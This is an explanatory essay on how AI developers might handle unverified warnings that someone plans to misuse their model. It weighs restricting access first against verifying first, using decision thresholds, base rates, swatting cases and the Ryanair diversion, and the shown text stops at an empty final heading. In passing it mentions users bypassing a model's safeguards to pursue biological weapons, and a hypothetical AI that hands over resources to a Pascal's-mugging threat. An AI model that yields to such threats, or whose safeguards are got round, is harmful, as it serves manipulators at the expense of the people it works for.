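# Preparing to act on unverified warnings of planned misuse

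## Warnings of planned misuse and the responses open to an organisation

A warning of planned misuse is information that someone intends to use a product, a service or a place to do harm. Some warnings come from outside informants or other organisations, and others from the organisation's own monitoring. Many arrive with a deadline, so the organisation must decide what to do before it can find out whether the warning is true. Police forces, airlines and schools have long faced this problem with bomb threats, and AI developers now face it too.

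In a hypothetical case, a company that develops a large AI model receives an anonymous email on a Friday evening. The sender names a group and says it will use the model over the weekend to attack hospital networks. The email contains no evidence, and most of the staff who could investigate have gone home. If the warning is true and the company does nothing, hospitals may lose access to their patient records, but shutting down the model over a hoax would needlessly cut off all the company's customers, perhaps including some hospitals.

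### Unverified, specific, credible, imminent

A warning is unverified until something independent of its source confirms it. In March 2025, the American Hospital Association (AHA) and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, heard from several contacts about a social media post alleging that terrorists were planning a coordinated attack on hospitals in several cities. The two bodies alerted the sector in *Potential Terror Threat Targeted at Health Sector* (2025), adding that they had nothing to "corroborate or discount" the threat. They had many reports, but all of them led back to the same post, so none independently confirmed the threat.

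A specific warning names a target, a time, a method or a person, so the recipient can limit its response to what is named. The Friday email is fairly specific because it names a group, a kind of target and a weekend. Whether it is specific enough depends on whether the group's name leads to any account, which the sender may not know.

A warning is credible if it is likely enough to be true, judging by the source, the content and whatever else the recipient knows. The company has little evidence about an anonymous sender, but an email that described the group's tools correctly would deserve more weight than one that did not. Credibility and specificity vary separately. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* provides for an "Elevated" alert when a threat is credible but general in both timing and location, and an "Imminent" alert when it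 is credible, specific and impending, or when an attack has begun. The department issued neither between the system's launch in 2011 and that update. Both qualities also come in degrees. For bomb threats, CISA (2025), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, ranks vague and indirect threats lowest and direct, specific and realistic ones highest. Between them are threats that someone could carry out but that do not seem entirely realistic, which is roughly where the Friday email belongs.

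An imminent threat is one that may be carried out before the usual checks are finished. Imminence affects the procedure but does not make a warning more likely to be true. *Duty to Warn*, a July 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence agencies to warn an intended victim when they hold "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. If the threat is too imminent for the normal consultation with other agencies, they may deliver the warning at once and notify those agencies within five days, but the standard of evidence stays the same.

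### Outside tips and internal flags

An AI developer also gets warnings from its own systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that scan what users write and do. When the tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff read it in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which colleagues assess the risk against structured criteria.

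A tip contains a claim about someone's intentions but doesn't identify their account, and the informant may be mistaken or malicious. With a flag, the company has the account and the user's words but has to guess the intention. A user who asks how to break into a hospital's network may be a criminal, a novelist or a security tester hired by the hospital. Users who do mean harm seldom spell out the plan, so OpenAI allows its staff to refer a case to the police even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing.

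The most useful warnings combine an outside report with evidence from the organisation's own records. In May 2024, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a source that the company considered credible told it that a suspected China-based hacking group was sending emails with malicious attachments to OpenAI employees. The tip concerned only the emails, but when OpenAI's analysts examined the infrastructure behind them, they found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure for research into software vulnerabilities, and the company banned the accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Account records like these can corroborate an outside report because the informant normally has no hand in them. However, an informant who wants to frame a group could open an account in its name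 and then send the warning, so a matching name is weaker evidence than a matching history of use.

### The stages of a response

Whatever the organisation decides, its response passes through roughly the same stages. The first is intake, in which someone has to read the warning, even one emailed on a Friday night, note how and when it arrived, and hand it to a person with the power to act. Intake also includes keeping evidence that would otherwise disappear. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to preserving a user's data for 90 days if the authorities make a valid preservation request, and for another 90 if they renew it. Without a request, the company might not keep the records.

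Triage is the quick first sorting of warnings by urgency and likely truth. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a scheme from cybersecurity for AI developers whose models are already in use. It divides alerts into real incidents, false alarms and benign events, such as a penetration test, in which a company has its own defences attacked to find weak points. It also recommends ranking alerts by expected impact. Nobody can tell within an hour which category the Friday email belongs to, but a team can decide how urgently to handle it. It should go to the front of the queue, because the target is hospitals and there are at most two days to act.

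The company may then impose an interim measure, a restriction that holds while the checking goes on and has a set time for review. These measures range from limiting a single account to withdrawing a model from all its users, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For the Friday email, a modest measure would be to suspend any account that matches the group's name until noon on Saturday, when a designated manager must lift or renew the suspension. Besides inconveniencing an innocent user, a suspension also alerts the group that someone has noticed. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, defenders sometimes prefer to leave an intruder undisturbed until they know who it is and how to keep them out.

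Checking a warning means looking for evidence that does not come from the sender. The company can search its account records for the group and its conversation logs for work on hospital systems, and write back to the sender with questions. It can also ask other developers, the police and the hospitals' own security bodies what they know. This takes time, and in the hospital case of 2025, eight days passed between the first reports and 26 March, when AHA and Health-ISAC (2025) relayed that the FBI, after an extensive investigation, had identified no specific credible threat to hospitals in any US city. A developer with a weekend deadline will usually have to act on a partial check, mostly of its own data.

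Referral passes the case to the police or another public authority. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to an Albanian-language news report, Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*, the company told the FBI about a 25-year-old man in Florida who had written detailed plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. In May the FBI gave two months of his conversations to the county sheriff, whose officers arrested him the same month. In August he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Nobody outside the company can tell how typical this case is. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but published no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

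The last stage is release or escalation. If the checks find nothing, the company lifts the interim measure and ought to tell the users it affected. If they support the warning, the company makes the suspension permanent, looks for related accounts and takes the case to more senior staff, who can order wider restrictions. This order of stages is a default, and if hospitals are at risk, the company might well call the police or the hospitals before it has finished checking.

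### Hosted and open-weight models

These responses depend on the developer being able to see and stop what its users do. It can if the model is hosted, meaning that users reach it through the developer's servers. The developer then holds both account records, such as the address a user registered with, and the conversations themselves. US authorities need at least a subpoena to get account records from OpenAI and a warrant to get conversations, unless the company believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. They must also identify the account unambiguously, and a group's name from an anonymous email would not be enough.

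The developer can also suspend accounts, and routinely does. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users in under two years, banning accounts and sharing some of its findings with partners.

But a developer can suspend only the accounts it can find. OpenAI (2025) banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who ran several accounts through proxies, servers that hide where a connection comes from. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, admitted in a letter to a Canadian minister that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public. People who use the model through another company's product are even harder to identify, since the developer may know only its direct customer.

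An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers in the trained system, anyone can download and run on their own machines. If the group in the Friday email is using one, its developer has no account to look up, no log to search and no access to suspend. The developer can still pass the warning to the police and the hospitals, but can do little else. Taking down the download page does not affect copies already made. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*, OpenAI found that the makers of a surveillance tool had developed it partly with a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. Meta did not confirm that its service was involved, and said that if it was, it was one of many available. The makers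 had also used OpenAI's hosted models to debug code, which left traces. The developer of a hosted model faces the same limits if someone steals its weights and publishes them.

### Two errors, and why preparation matters

An organisation that receives a warning can raise a false alarm, by acting when nobody planned any harm, or miss a threat, by failing to act in time when the warning was true. For a given quality of evidence, an organisation that acts more readily will miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms.

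How often a response affects innocent people depends on the base rate, the share of warnings of a given kind that turn out to be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer receives 1,000 anonymous tips about planned attacks on hospitals and that 10 of them are true. A quick search of its records finds a suspicious account for 8 of the 10 true tips and 99 of the 990 false ones. If the developer suspends accounts whenever the search finds something, it will act 107 times, be right 8 times, and miss two real attacks. The search raises the odds that a tip is true from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13, but most of the suspensions still hit people who planned nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a suspension harms them and how much an attack would harm the hospitals.

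Better evidence reduces both errors, but getting it takes people and time, and on a Friday evening the company has only the people and rules it arranged beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend doing much of the work in advance. A developer should write down what triggers a restriction, which temporary measures staff may use while they investigate, and who decides when the top managers are unavailable. It should agree with customers by contract that it may restrict access, and work out fallbacks with those in safety-critical fields. These arrangements are hard to improvise over a weekend, as is surge capacity, the trained people, tools and authority that an organisation can add within hours when warnings exceed the normal load.

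Organisations can also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under the ODNI directive, one senior officer confirms that a warning is credible and specific, and a different one decides on any waiver. If they doubt whether the information meets the threshold, they must resolve the doubt in favour of telling the intended victim, unless one of the listed grounds for a waiver applies. AI developers have no shared rule like this for cutting off access, and there are three main positions on what it should be.

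*Restrict first* means limiting access before checking the warning. On Friday evening, the company would suspend every account it could link to the group, or limit access to the model more widely if it could link none, and then investigate.

Under *verify first*, the company would start its search at once but leave everyone's access unchanged until evidence other than the email supported the claim.

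*Graded response* means agreeing on measures in advance and choosing among them according to the strength of the warning. The email alone might lead only to closer monitoring. Finding a matching account might lead to its suspension, and signs of an attack in progress might lead to cutting off access much more widely.

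## The case for restricting access first and checking afterwards

People who would restrict first point out that suspending an innocent group is easier to put right than failing to suspend a guilty one. The company can restore an innocent group's accounts on Saturday after suspending them on Friday evening, and apologise, but if it leaves a guilty group's accounts open and the hospitals lose their records, it cannot give patients back the care they missed.

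In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) calls this attitude "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". He likens early precautions to buying an option. When regulators know little about a possible irreversible loss, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In his main example, climate change, the sacrifice is an early cut in emissions. For an AI developer, it would be suspending service to some users for a weekend. Sunstein concedes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. A customer who loses a weekend's work does not get the weekend back. The argument therefore holds only if the harm from an attack is much larger than the harm from a suspension, as well as harder to repair.

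Governments accept similar reasoning in other fields. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, find the same logic in US security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government began to act on threats before it could prove them. Stronger versions of this reasoning also shift the burden of proof, so a developer would keep an account suspended until its owner showed that the warning was false. That is hard to do when the accusation concerns an intention.

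Checking can also take longer than the attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, detected in mid-September 2025, that used AI to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, though it banned accounts as it found them. According to Fortune (2025), AI did 80–90% of the work and made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack. Anthropic began with suspicious activity on its own service. A company that begins with an anonymous email has less evidence, and a group that plans to strike within days could finish long before a ten-day investigation does.

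The argument is even stronger for biological weapons. One of the time-sensitive emergencies in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a case in which users bypass a released model's safeguards to develop such weapons. If they succeeded, banning their accounts afterwards would not contain the weapons.

### A threshold for acting

A short calculation shows how likely a warning must be before a restriction is worth its cost. Suppose that the restriction costs C, that the threatened attack would do harm L, that the restriction would avert a fraction e of that harm, and that the warning is true with probability p. If the company does nothing, the expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is pL. If the company restricts access, it pays C whether or not the warning is true, and there is still a probability p that an attack does the part of the harm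 that the restriction fails to avert. The expected loss is then C + p(1 − e)L. Restricting is the better choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL).

Meteorologists have long used a simpler version of this formula to decide when bad weather justifies protection. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that someone who faces the same choice repeatedly does best in the long run by protecting whenever the probability exceeds C/L. This is the formula above with e = 1, meaning that protection works completely. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers protection that only reduces the loss. If M is the total loss with protection in place, including its cost, the threshold is C/(L + C − M). Substituting M = C + (1 − e)L gives C/(eL) again.

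The threshold can vary widely with the cost of the restriction. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on hospitals would do $10 billion of harm and that a restriction would avert half of it. A targeted restriction, such as suspending a few accounts, might cost $20,000 in staff time and lost business, so it would be worth imposing if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 0.0004%, or 1 in 250,000. A model-wide restriction, like Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, might cost $50 million, so it would be worth imposing if that chance exceeds 1%.

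Nobody can say with any confidence whether the Friday email is 0.5% or 3% likely to be true, but the company does not always need to know. Security analysts often use what Slate describes as break-even analysis, in which they calculate how many attacks would have to take place to justify an expense, then ask whether that many are plausible. The threshold for suspending a matching account is a 1 in 250,000 chance that the tip is true. Almost any tip that is not obvious nonsense exceeds that, so the case for suspension barely depends on the estimate. The threshold for a model-wide restriction is 1%, so that decision depends almost entirely on the estimate. In the earlier invented example, where 10 tips in 1,000 were true, an unchecked tip would be exactly at that threshold.

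The threshold also moves with the harm at stake and with how well the restriction works.

| Harm (L) | Share averted (e) | Threshold for a $20,000 restriction | Threshold for a $50 million restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.0004% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05 | 0.004% | 10% |
| $100 million | 0.5 | 0.04% | 100% |

With $100 million at stake, a model-wide restriction would not pay for itself even if the company were certain of the attack. In every row, the targeted restriction is worth imposing in response to a warning that is 1% likely to be true.

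These thresholds compare each restriction with doing nothing, but a company that can suspend the group's accounts should compare a wider cut-off with suspending only those accounts. Suppose suspending the accounts averts 50% of the $10 billion and cutting off every user averts 60%. The company would then pay almost $50 million more to avert another $1 billion, which makes sense only if the warning is at least 5% likely to be true. The 1% threshold applies when the company cannot find the accounts and has no narrower measure.

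Even with a perfect estimate of p, the rule would produce many false alarms, because it minimises the average loss, not the number of mistakes. Some organisations have reason to be more cautious than the rule. Carter notes that a business with little capital, which might not survive a run of bad losses, would protect itself more often than the long-run rule recommends and accept a higher average cost in return. In his example of rain forecasts for Boston in 1967, the long-run rule was the cheapest at most ratios of cost to loss.

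### What the formula leaves out

A developer that counts only its own lost revenue will set C too low. Hospitals' security staff may be using the same model to find and repair weaknesses, and a model-wide restriction would take it from them on the weekend when they needed it most. Stern and Wiener call such side effects countervailing risks, and argue that governments should weigh them against the risk a measure is meant to reduce. These side effects can be large. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart list 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003, because of the fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening, among the overlooked costs of US security after 2001. If the loss of access did $100 million of harm to hospitals' defences, the full cost of the model-wide restriction would be $150 million and its threshold would rise from 1% to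 3%.

Attackers can also lower e by responding to a restriction. The group might open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or move to a rival's model or an open-weight one. Stern and Wiener observe that terrorists adapt to defensive measures, and that analysts who ignore this will overrate those measures. How much e falls depends on the deadline. A group that loses its accounts on Friday night may be unable to rebuild its tools around another model by Saturday, but it probably could within a month. Suspensions therefore do the most good shortly before an attack, when there is also the least time to check. If switching were so easy that a restriction averted only 5% of the harm, the model-wide threshold would be 10%, as in the table.

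The formula also treats the decision as now or never, although the company could spend a few hours checking and then decide. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (2020) extends the meteorologists' model to this choice, which depends partly on how the next forecast might change today's probability. Suppose a six-hour search would settle whether the Friday email was true, and a model-wide restriction imposed after it would avert 40% of the harm instead of 50%. If the warning is true, waiting costs $1 billion. If it is false, waiting saves the $50 million cost of a needless restriction. The company should then cut off all users before the search only if the warning is at least about 5% likely to be true. At 3%, it would do better to wait, even though 3% is three times the original threshold. Real searches are less conclusive, so the company has less to gain by waiting for them.

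But by the same arithmetic, waiting saves a trivial amount when a suspension costs $20,000, so the company should suspend the accounts and search at the same time.

### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributes a strong version of this view to Dick Cheney, then US vice president, in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, intelligence officials told Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden a few weeks before the September attacks. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. Suskind, who reads out the passage in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, comments that this separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had largely kept together.

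The argument for acting first is partly sound. Stern and Wiener calculate that a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year, and they think a single disaster of that size deserves extra weight. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) agrees in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* that even smaller probabilities can justify action, and points out that people get vaccinated against diseases they have much less than a 1% chance of catching.

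Restricting access is worthwhile when C is less than peL, but the doctrine treats a 1% chance as certainty, in effect replacing p with 1. If a restriction would avert $5 billion of harm should the warning be true, and the chance of that is 1%, the formula justifies spending up to $50 million, while the doctrine would justify up to $5 billion.

The standard objection is that the doctrine ignores the harm the response itself can do. Sunstein makes this objection in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, and Jeremy Waldron's review of the book in the London Review of Books (2008) applies it to Iraq, where the United States went to war partly because of a chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and where tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis died as a result. Paulos adds that an enormous number of threats will seem 1% likely to someone, so a government that acted on all of them would never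 stop. He imagines a doctor who orders chemotherapy for a sore throat and fatigue because the chance of cancer is at least 1% and further tests would take too long.

A defender of the formula could answer that the war failed its test, because the cost, C, was far higher than the government expected. Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability of weapons could have justified an invasion if its costs had been small. The Bush administration appeared to predict a cost below $100 billion, but by mid-2005 the war had cost the federal budget over $150 billion and nobody had found the weapons. The estimate of p was wrong too, and there was pressure to set it too high. Stern and Wiener quote a British inquiry's finding that "memory of past failures can cause over-estimation next time around". Staff at an AI developer that had just missed a real attack would feel the same pressure, and would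 probably overestimate the chance that the next tip was true.

### Stakes without limit

Putting the cost of acting back into the calculation does not solve the problem if L has no upper limit. As L grows, the threshold C/(eL) shrinks towards zero, until any warning justifies any response. The sender of an anonymous email can make the threatened harm as large as they like. If the Friday email had described a pandemic that would do $100 trillion of harm, the threshold for a model-wide restriction would have fallen from 1% to one in a million, with no more evidence from the sender.

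Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to act as if God exists. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy all paperclips unless the AI hands over a few resources. If the AI maximises expected value, it will comply even if the chance that the threat is real is only one in a trillion.

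In practice, people do not treat the largest risks as certainties. The Environmental Defense Fund gives the example of strangelets, hypothetical particles that could destroy the Earth in a fraction of a second. Scientists' upper limits on the yearly chance of this range from 0.0000000002% to 0.002%. The organisation would support more research and weigh the risk against the benefits of the particle colliders that might produce strangelets, but it rejects treating the risk as a certainty.

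There is also a theoretical reason to set a probability below which warnings can be ignored. Under stochastic dominance, a weaker rule than maximising expected value, one option beats another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that, for people who are already very uncertain about outcomes, this rule supports many of the same gambles as expected value but does not require them to act on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme result. This allows them to take a 1% warning seriously and ignore a one-in-a-trillion threat, but a manager on duty on a Friday night needs a simpler rule.

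### Caps and time limits

A developer can keep the advantages of restricting first if it limits in advance what an unverified warning can trigger. One limit is that the developer, not the sender, should estimate L, the worst that someone could do with the model, using its own tests. If those tests show that the model gives little help with biological weapons, an email about a pandemic should carry no more weight than one about hospitals. A very large claim may even deserve a lower p, since a hoaxer who wants a shutdown has a reason to make one.

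The cut-off can also be limited in time. If a cut-off for the whole 48-hour weekend costs $50 million, and the cost is proportional to the hours, a six-hour cut-off while staff search the records costs $6.25 million. If acting at once rather than after the search averts another 10% of the harm, or $1 billion, the short cut-off is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above about 0.6%. The threshold is nearly 5% for a cut-off that lasts the whole weekend regardless of the search. The real saving would be smaller, because some customers would leave after an interruption of any length.

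European food law already works in a similar way. Article 7 of the *General Food Law*, in the version that applies in Great Britain, permits provisional measures when there may be a danger to health but the science is uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, restrict trade no more than necessary, and be reviewed within a reasonable period. In an emergency, the European Commission can suspend imports of a food before the normal procedure is complete. According to Ireland's food safety authority, the Commission must then confirm, amend, revoke or extend the suspension within 10 working days and publish its reasons. That would be far too long for a developer facing a weekend deadline, but the developer could still restrict access first and check afterwards.

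The Commission can extend a measure, so its deadline forces a decision but does not guarantee that the measure will end. A developer could be stricter and require new evidence for every renewal. Otherwise a warning that nobody can disprove might keep accounts suspended for months. The developer also needs to limit how often it restricts access before checking. A hoaxer who triggered a six-hour model-wide cut-off every weekend would cost the company $325 million a year, even though no single interruption exceeded the cap.

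## The case for waiting for a specific and credible warning

People who would verify a warning before acting on it worry more about hoaxers than attackers. They argue that most warnings are false, and that a company that restricts access because of a false one hurts someone who planned no harm. A company that acts on every tip also lets strangers decide who may use its product.

The ODNI directive is a precedent for this view. It requires intelligence agencies to warn a possible victim only when their information is credible and specific. Cutting off a customer is a more serious step than giving a warning, so it seems odd that a company should need less evidence to do it. But the directive sets out when agencies must warn, and it can be reasonable to require more evidence before obliging someone to act than before allowing them to.

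### Why most tips that pass triage are still false

Suppose that 1 tip in 10,000 is real, and that triage passes 90% of the real tips and 1% of the false ones. Out of a million tips, 100 are real and 999,900 are false. Triage passes 90 of the real tips and 9,999 of the false ones, so only about 1 in 112 of the tips that pass is real.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of real tips that pass and f the share of false tips that pass, the chance that a tip which passes is real is

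sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Most people expect a much higher figure, often near 90%, because they hear that triage catches 90% of real tips and take this to mean that 90% of the tips it flags are real. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Whole numbers make it easier to avoid. For every real tip there are 9,999 false ones, and triage passes 1% of those, so the reviewer sees about 100 false tips for each real one. A reviewer who handled ten flagged tips a month would see a real one about once a year.

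Further checks help a great deal if each is as good as triage and independent of the others.

| Checks passed | Chance that the tip is real | Real tips wrongly rejected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 19% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% |

The best argument for waiting is that a second check takes a tip from unlikely to be true to roughly even odds, and a third makes it nearly certain. But a company that waited for all three would reject more than a quarter of real tips, and would miss the attacks that took place while it was still checking. The checks also have to be independent, which is hard to ensure when the sender may have planted the account that a search finds.

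### Where a figure of 1 in 10,000 could come from

The FBI's experience makes 1 in 10,000 plausible, though only for a very broad class of tips. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the public sent the bureau about 219,000 tips in the 2006 fiscal year. These produced just over 2,800 entries in Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking possible terrorist threats. Guardian also takes reports from other sources. The inspector general's audit, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Threat and Suspicious Incident Tracking System*, puts the total number of entries at about 108,000 between July 2004 and November 2007. The FBI found no link to terrorism in the overwhelming majority of them. Information in Guardian led to just over 600 criminal and terrorism investigations in the 15 months to December 2007.

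That is about 40 investigations a month from some 2,600 entries, or 1.5%. If the 2,800 entries from the public's tips had led to investigations at the same rate, there would have been about 43, or one for every 5,000 or so tips. If half of those investigations had uncovered a real plan, the base rate would be about one real plan in 10,000 tips. Both assumptions are guesses, and the periods do not match exactly.

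The figure is probably too low for warnings like the Friday email. The FBI takes tips on terrorism, theft, public corruption and other crimes, and by 2024 it received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day (The Washington Times, 2024). Many of these never mention a planned attack. Among tips that name a group, a target and a date, the share of real ones may well be higher. If that share were 1 in 100, as in the earlier invented example, a tip that passed the same triage would be real 48% of the time instead of 0.9%. The base rate therefore matters as much as the quality of the triage. A developer can learn its own base rate only by recording every tip and its outcome.

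### False warnings as weapons

So far the calculation treats false tips as accidents, but some are deliberate. On 23 May 2021, a Belarusian air traffic controller told the pilots of Ryanair flight 4978, which was flying from Athens to Vilnius, that there was a bomb on board that could go off over Vilnius, and recommended that they land in Minsk. The UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), reconstructed what followed in *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022).

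The pilots tried to check the warning by asking where it came from, and the controller told them that several airports had received an email. Under the airline's procedures, its operations centre rates threats by colour, but the pilots tried to reach the company and could not, so they asked the controller for the colour instead. The controller, who was secretly recording on his phone, later told investigators that he had passed the question to an unidentified man in the control room, whom he took for an officer of the Belarusian KGB. The man replied, "Let's make it red." Two minutes after hearing the colour, the pilots declared an emergency and turned towards Minsk.

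After the plane landed, the authorities arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his girlfriend, Sofia Sapega. Nobody found a bomb. Records from the sender's email provider in Switzerland show that the email to Minsk airport left at 09:56, about 26 minutes after the controller had warned the pilots. Belarus said an earlier copy had arrived at 09:25 but gave investigators no server logs, saying it had erased them under its data retention policy. The controller said his supervisor had told him about the bomb before the plane left Athens. In July 2022, ICAO (2022) announced that its council had found that the threat was deliberately false and that senior Belarusian officials had ordered staff to pass it on. Russia's representative objected to naming Belarus as the source.

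The false warning was specific, since the email named a flight, a date and a city. It also seemed corroborated because several airports had received it, but they all had the same email, and staff at Vilnius and Sofia did not read theirs until after the plane had landed. The pilots asked good questions, but every answer came from the same control room. ICAO concluded that contact between the pilots and their company would have changed the course of events.

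The case offers less support for always waiting. Pilots who believe there may be a bomb on board cannot circle until they are sure, and ICAO accepted that diverting could have been defensible if the email really had arrived first. An AI developer is in a better position because it can check its own records without going through the person who sent the warning.

Private individuals use the same method. In swatting, as the Justice Department describes it, a caller falsely reports violence at a victim's home to provoke a police response. Police who hear that a gunman is holding hostages can hardly wait for proof, and callers rely on that. In December 2017, two *Call of Duty* players fell out, and one asked a Los Angeles man, Tyler Barriss, to swat the other. The intended victim gave Barriss his former address in Wichita. Barriss told the police that a man there had killed his father and was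 holding his family hostage, and an officer shot and killed an uninvolved man who came out onto the porch. A court sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*.

Alan Filion, a teenager in California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024 and advertised the service for a fee. The Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* describes one call in which he posed as a senior federal officer, gave the officer's real home address and claimed to have killed the officer's mother. The correct address would have made the call more convincing, but it was not evidence of a murder.

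Some callers choose their targets for political reasons. A former leader of the extremist group Atomwaffen Division went to prison for his part in a swatting conspiracy that targeted journalists, a historic African American church and an Islamic centre, among others, according to the Justice Department's *Former Atomwaffen Division Leader Sentenced for Swatting Conspiracy*. Two members of a ring led from Romania by Thomasz Szabo targeted at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives. Prosecutors quoted in *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree* (Kunzelman, 2026) complained that the calls left fewer people free to respond to real emergencies. The two callers boasted to Szabo of wasting more than $500,000 of taxpayers' money in two days, according to Fox News's *Romanian national learns fate for swatting US officials*.

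### How someone could swat an AI user

If a developer acted on unverified warnings, anyone could get a user cut off from its AI model by sending an email. A company could report a rival's account the night before the rival launched a product, or a government could report exiled critics who use the model to translate their newsletter. A ransomware gang could report the security team of the hospital it was about to attack. Suspending the team's account as a precaution would then weaken the hospital's defences.

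The security team's case also changes the base-rate calculation. Triage might pass only 1% of false tips about users in general, but the team's conversations are full of questions about breaking into hospital networks, so a search of the records would seem to confirm the accusation. If informants pick victims whose accounts look suspicious, half of all false tips might pass. With the base rate still at 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 5,600 of the tips that passed would then be real, instead of 1 in 112.

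The base rate would also fall. People have little reason to send false tips to a company that checks them first, but if the company becomes known for suspending accounts within minutes, people like Filion's customers will have a reason to. Twice as many false tips would roughly halve the base rate, so a developer cannot assume that a rate it measured under a cautious policy will hold under a more aggressive one.

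A false tip can do more harm if the developer passes it to the police. Officers might doubt an anonymous email, but they would probably give more weight to the same accusation from a large AI company, much as the pilots took a threat more seriously when it came from air traffic control. If the company forwards the name and address of someone whom an enemy has framed, armed officers may go to that person's home. The company can easily restore an account on Monday, but it can't withdraw a referral after the police have acted on it. The case for acting first depends on restrictions being reversible, so it does not cover referrals.

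### What the accused user can ask for

A user whose account stops working on Friday evening may assume that the service is down. Without notice, they cannot object or make other arrangements. A developer may want to delay notice to avoid alerting a guilty group, but that reason lasts only as long as the threat. If the tip concerned that weekend, the developer could explain the suspension on Monday, even if it had found nothing.

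The notice also has to give reasons that the user can answer. "You violated our policies" is too vague. If the notice says "We received a report that this account would be used to attack hospital networks this weekend," a security tester can reply with the contract under which a hospital hired them. The company can say that much without identifying the informant. A contract or an employer's phone number is easy to check, unlike the user's intentions, and may settle the matter faster than a search of the logs.

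Appeals should be quick and go to someone other than the person who ordered the suspension. If appeals take two weeks, a user suspended for two days effectively has no appeal. A company that is ready to suspend accounts on a Friday night needs someone on duty on Saturday who can restore them. This would cost little if suspensions were rare. But if the company suspended everyone reported in a tip that passed triage in the example, about 111 of every 112 appeals would come from people who had done nothing.

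Privacy complicates the case for verifying first, because verification means looking into someone's affairs. An innocent user might rather lose access to the model for a weekend than have a stranger read a year of their conversations about their health or marriage. Low-level checks can also reach people whose work depends on confidentiality, such as journalists and clergy. The FBI can open an assessment on less evidence than a full investigation requires. Between 2018 and 2024 it opened about 100 on news organisations or their members, about 180 on religious organisations or their members and about 550 on public officials, according to Nextgov's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026). These counts do not show how many of the assessments were justified.

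A developer can limit the intrusion by searching in steps. For the Friday email, staff could begin with account records, such as the registered name and the account's opening date. An automated search could then check the past month's conversations for work on hospital systems, and a person would read only the ones it found. This keeps most innocent users' conversations private, although staff would still read the security testers' conversations.

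### Whether 0.9% is enough

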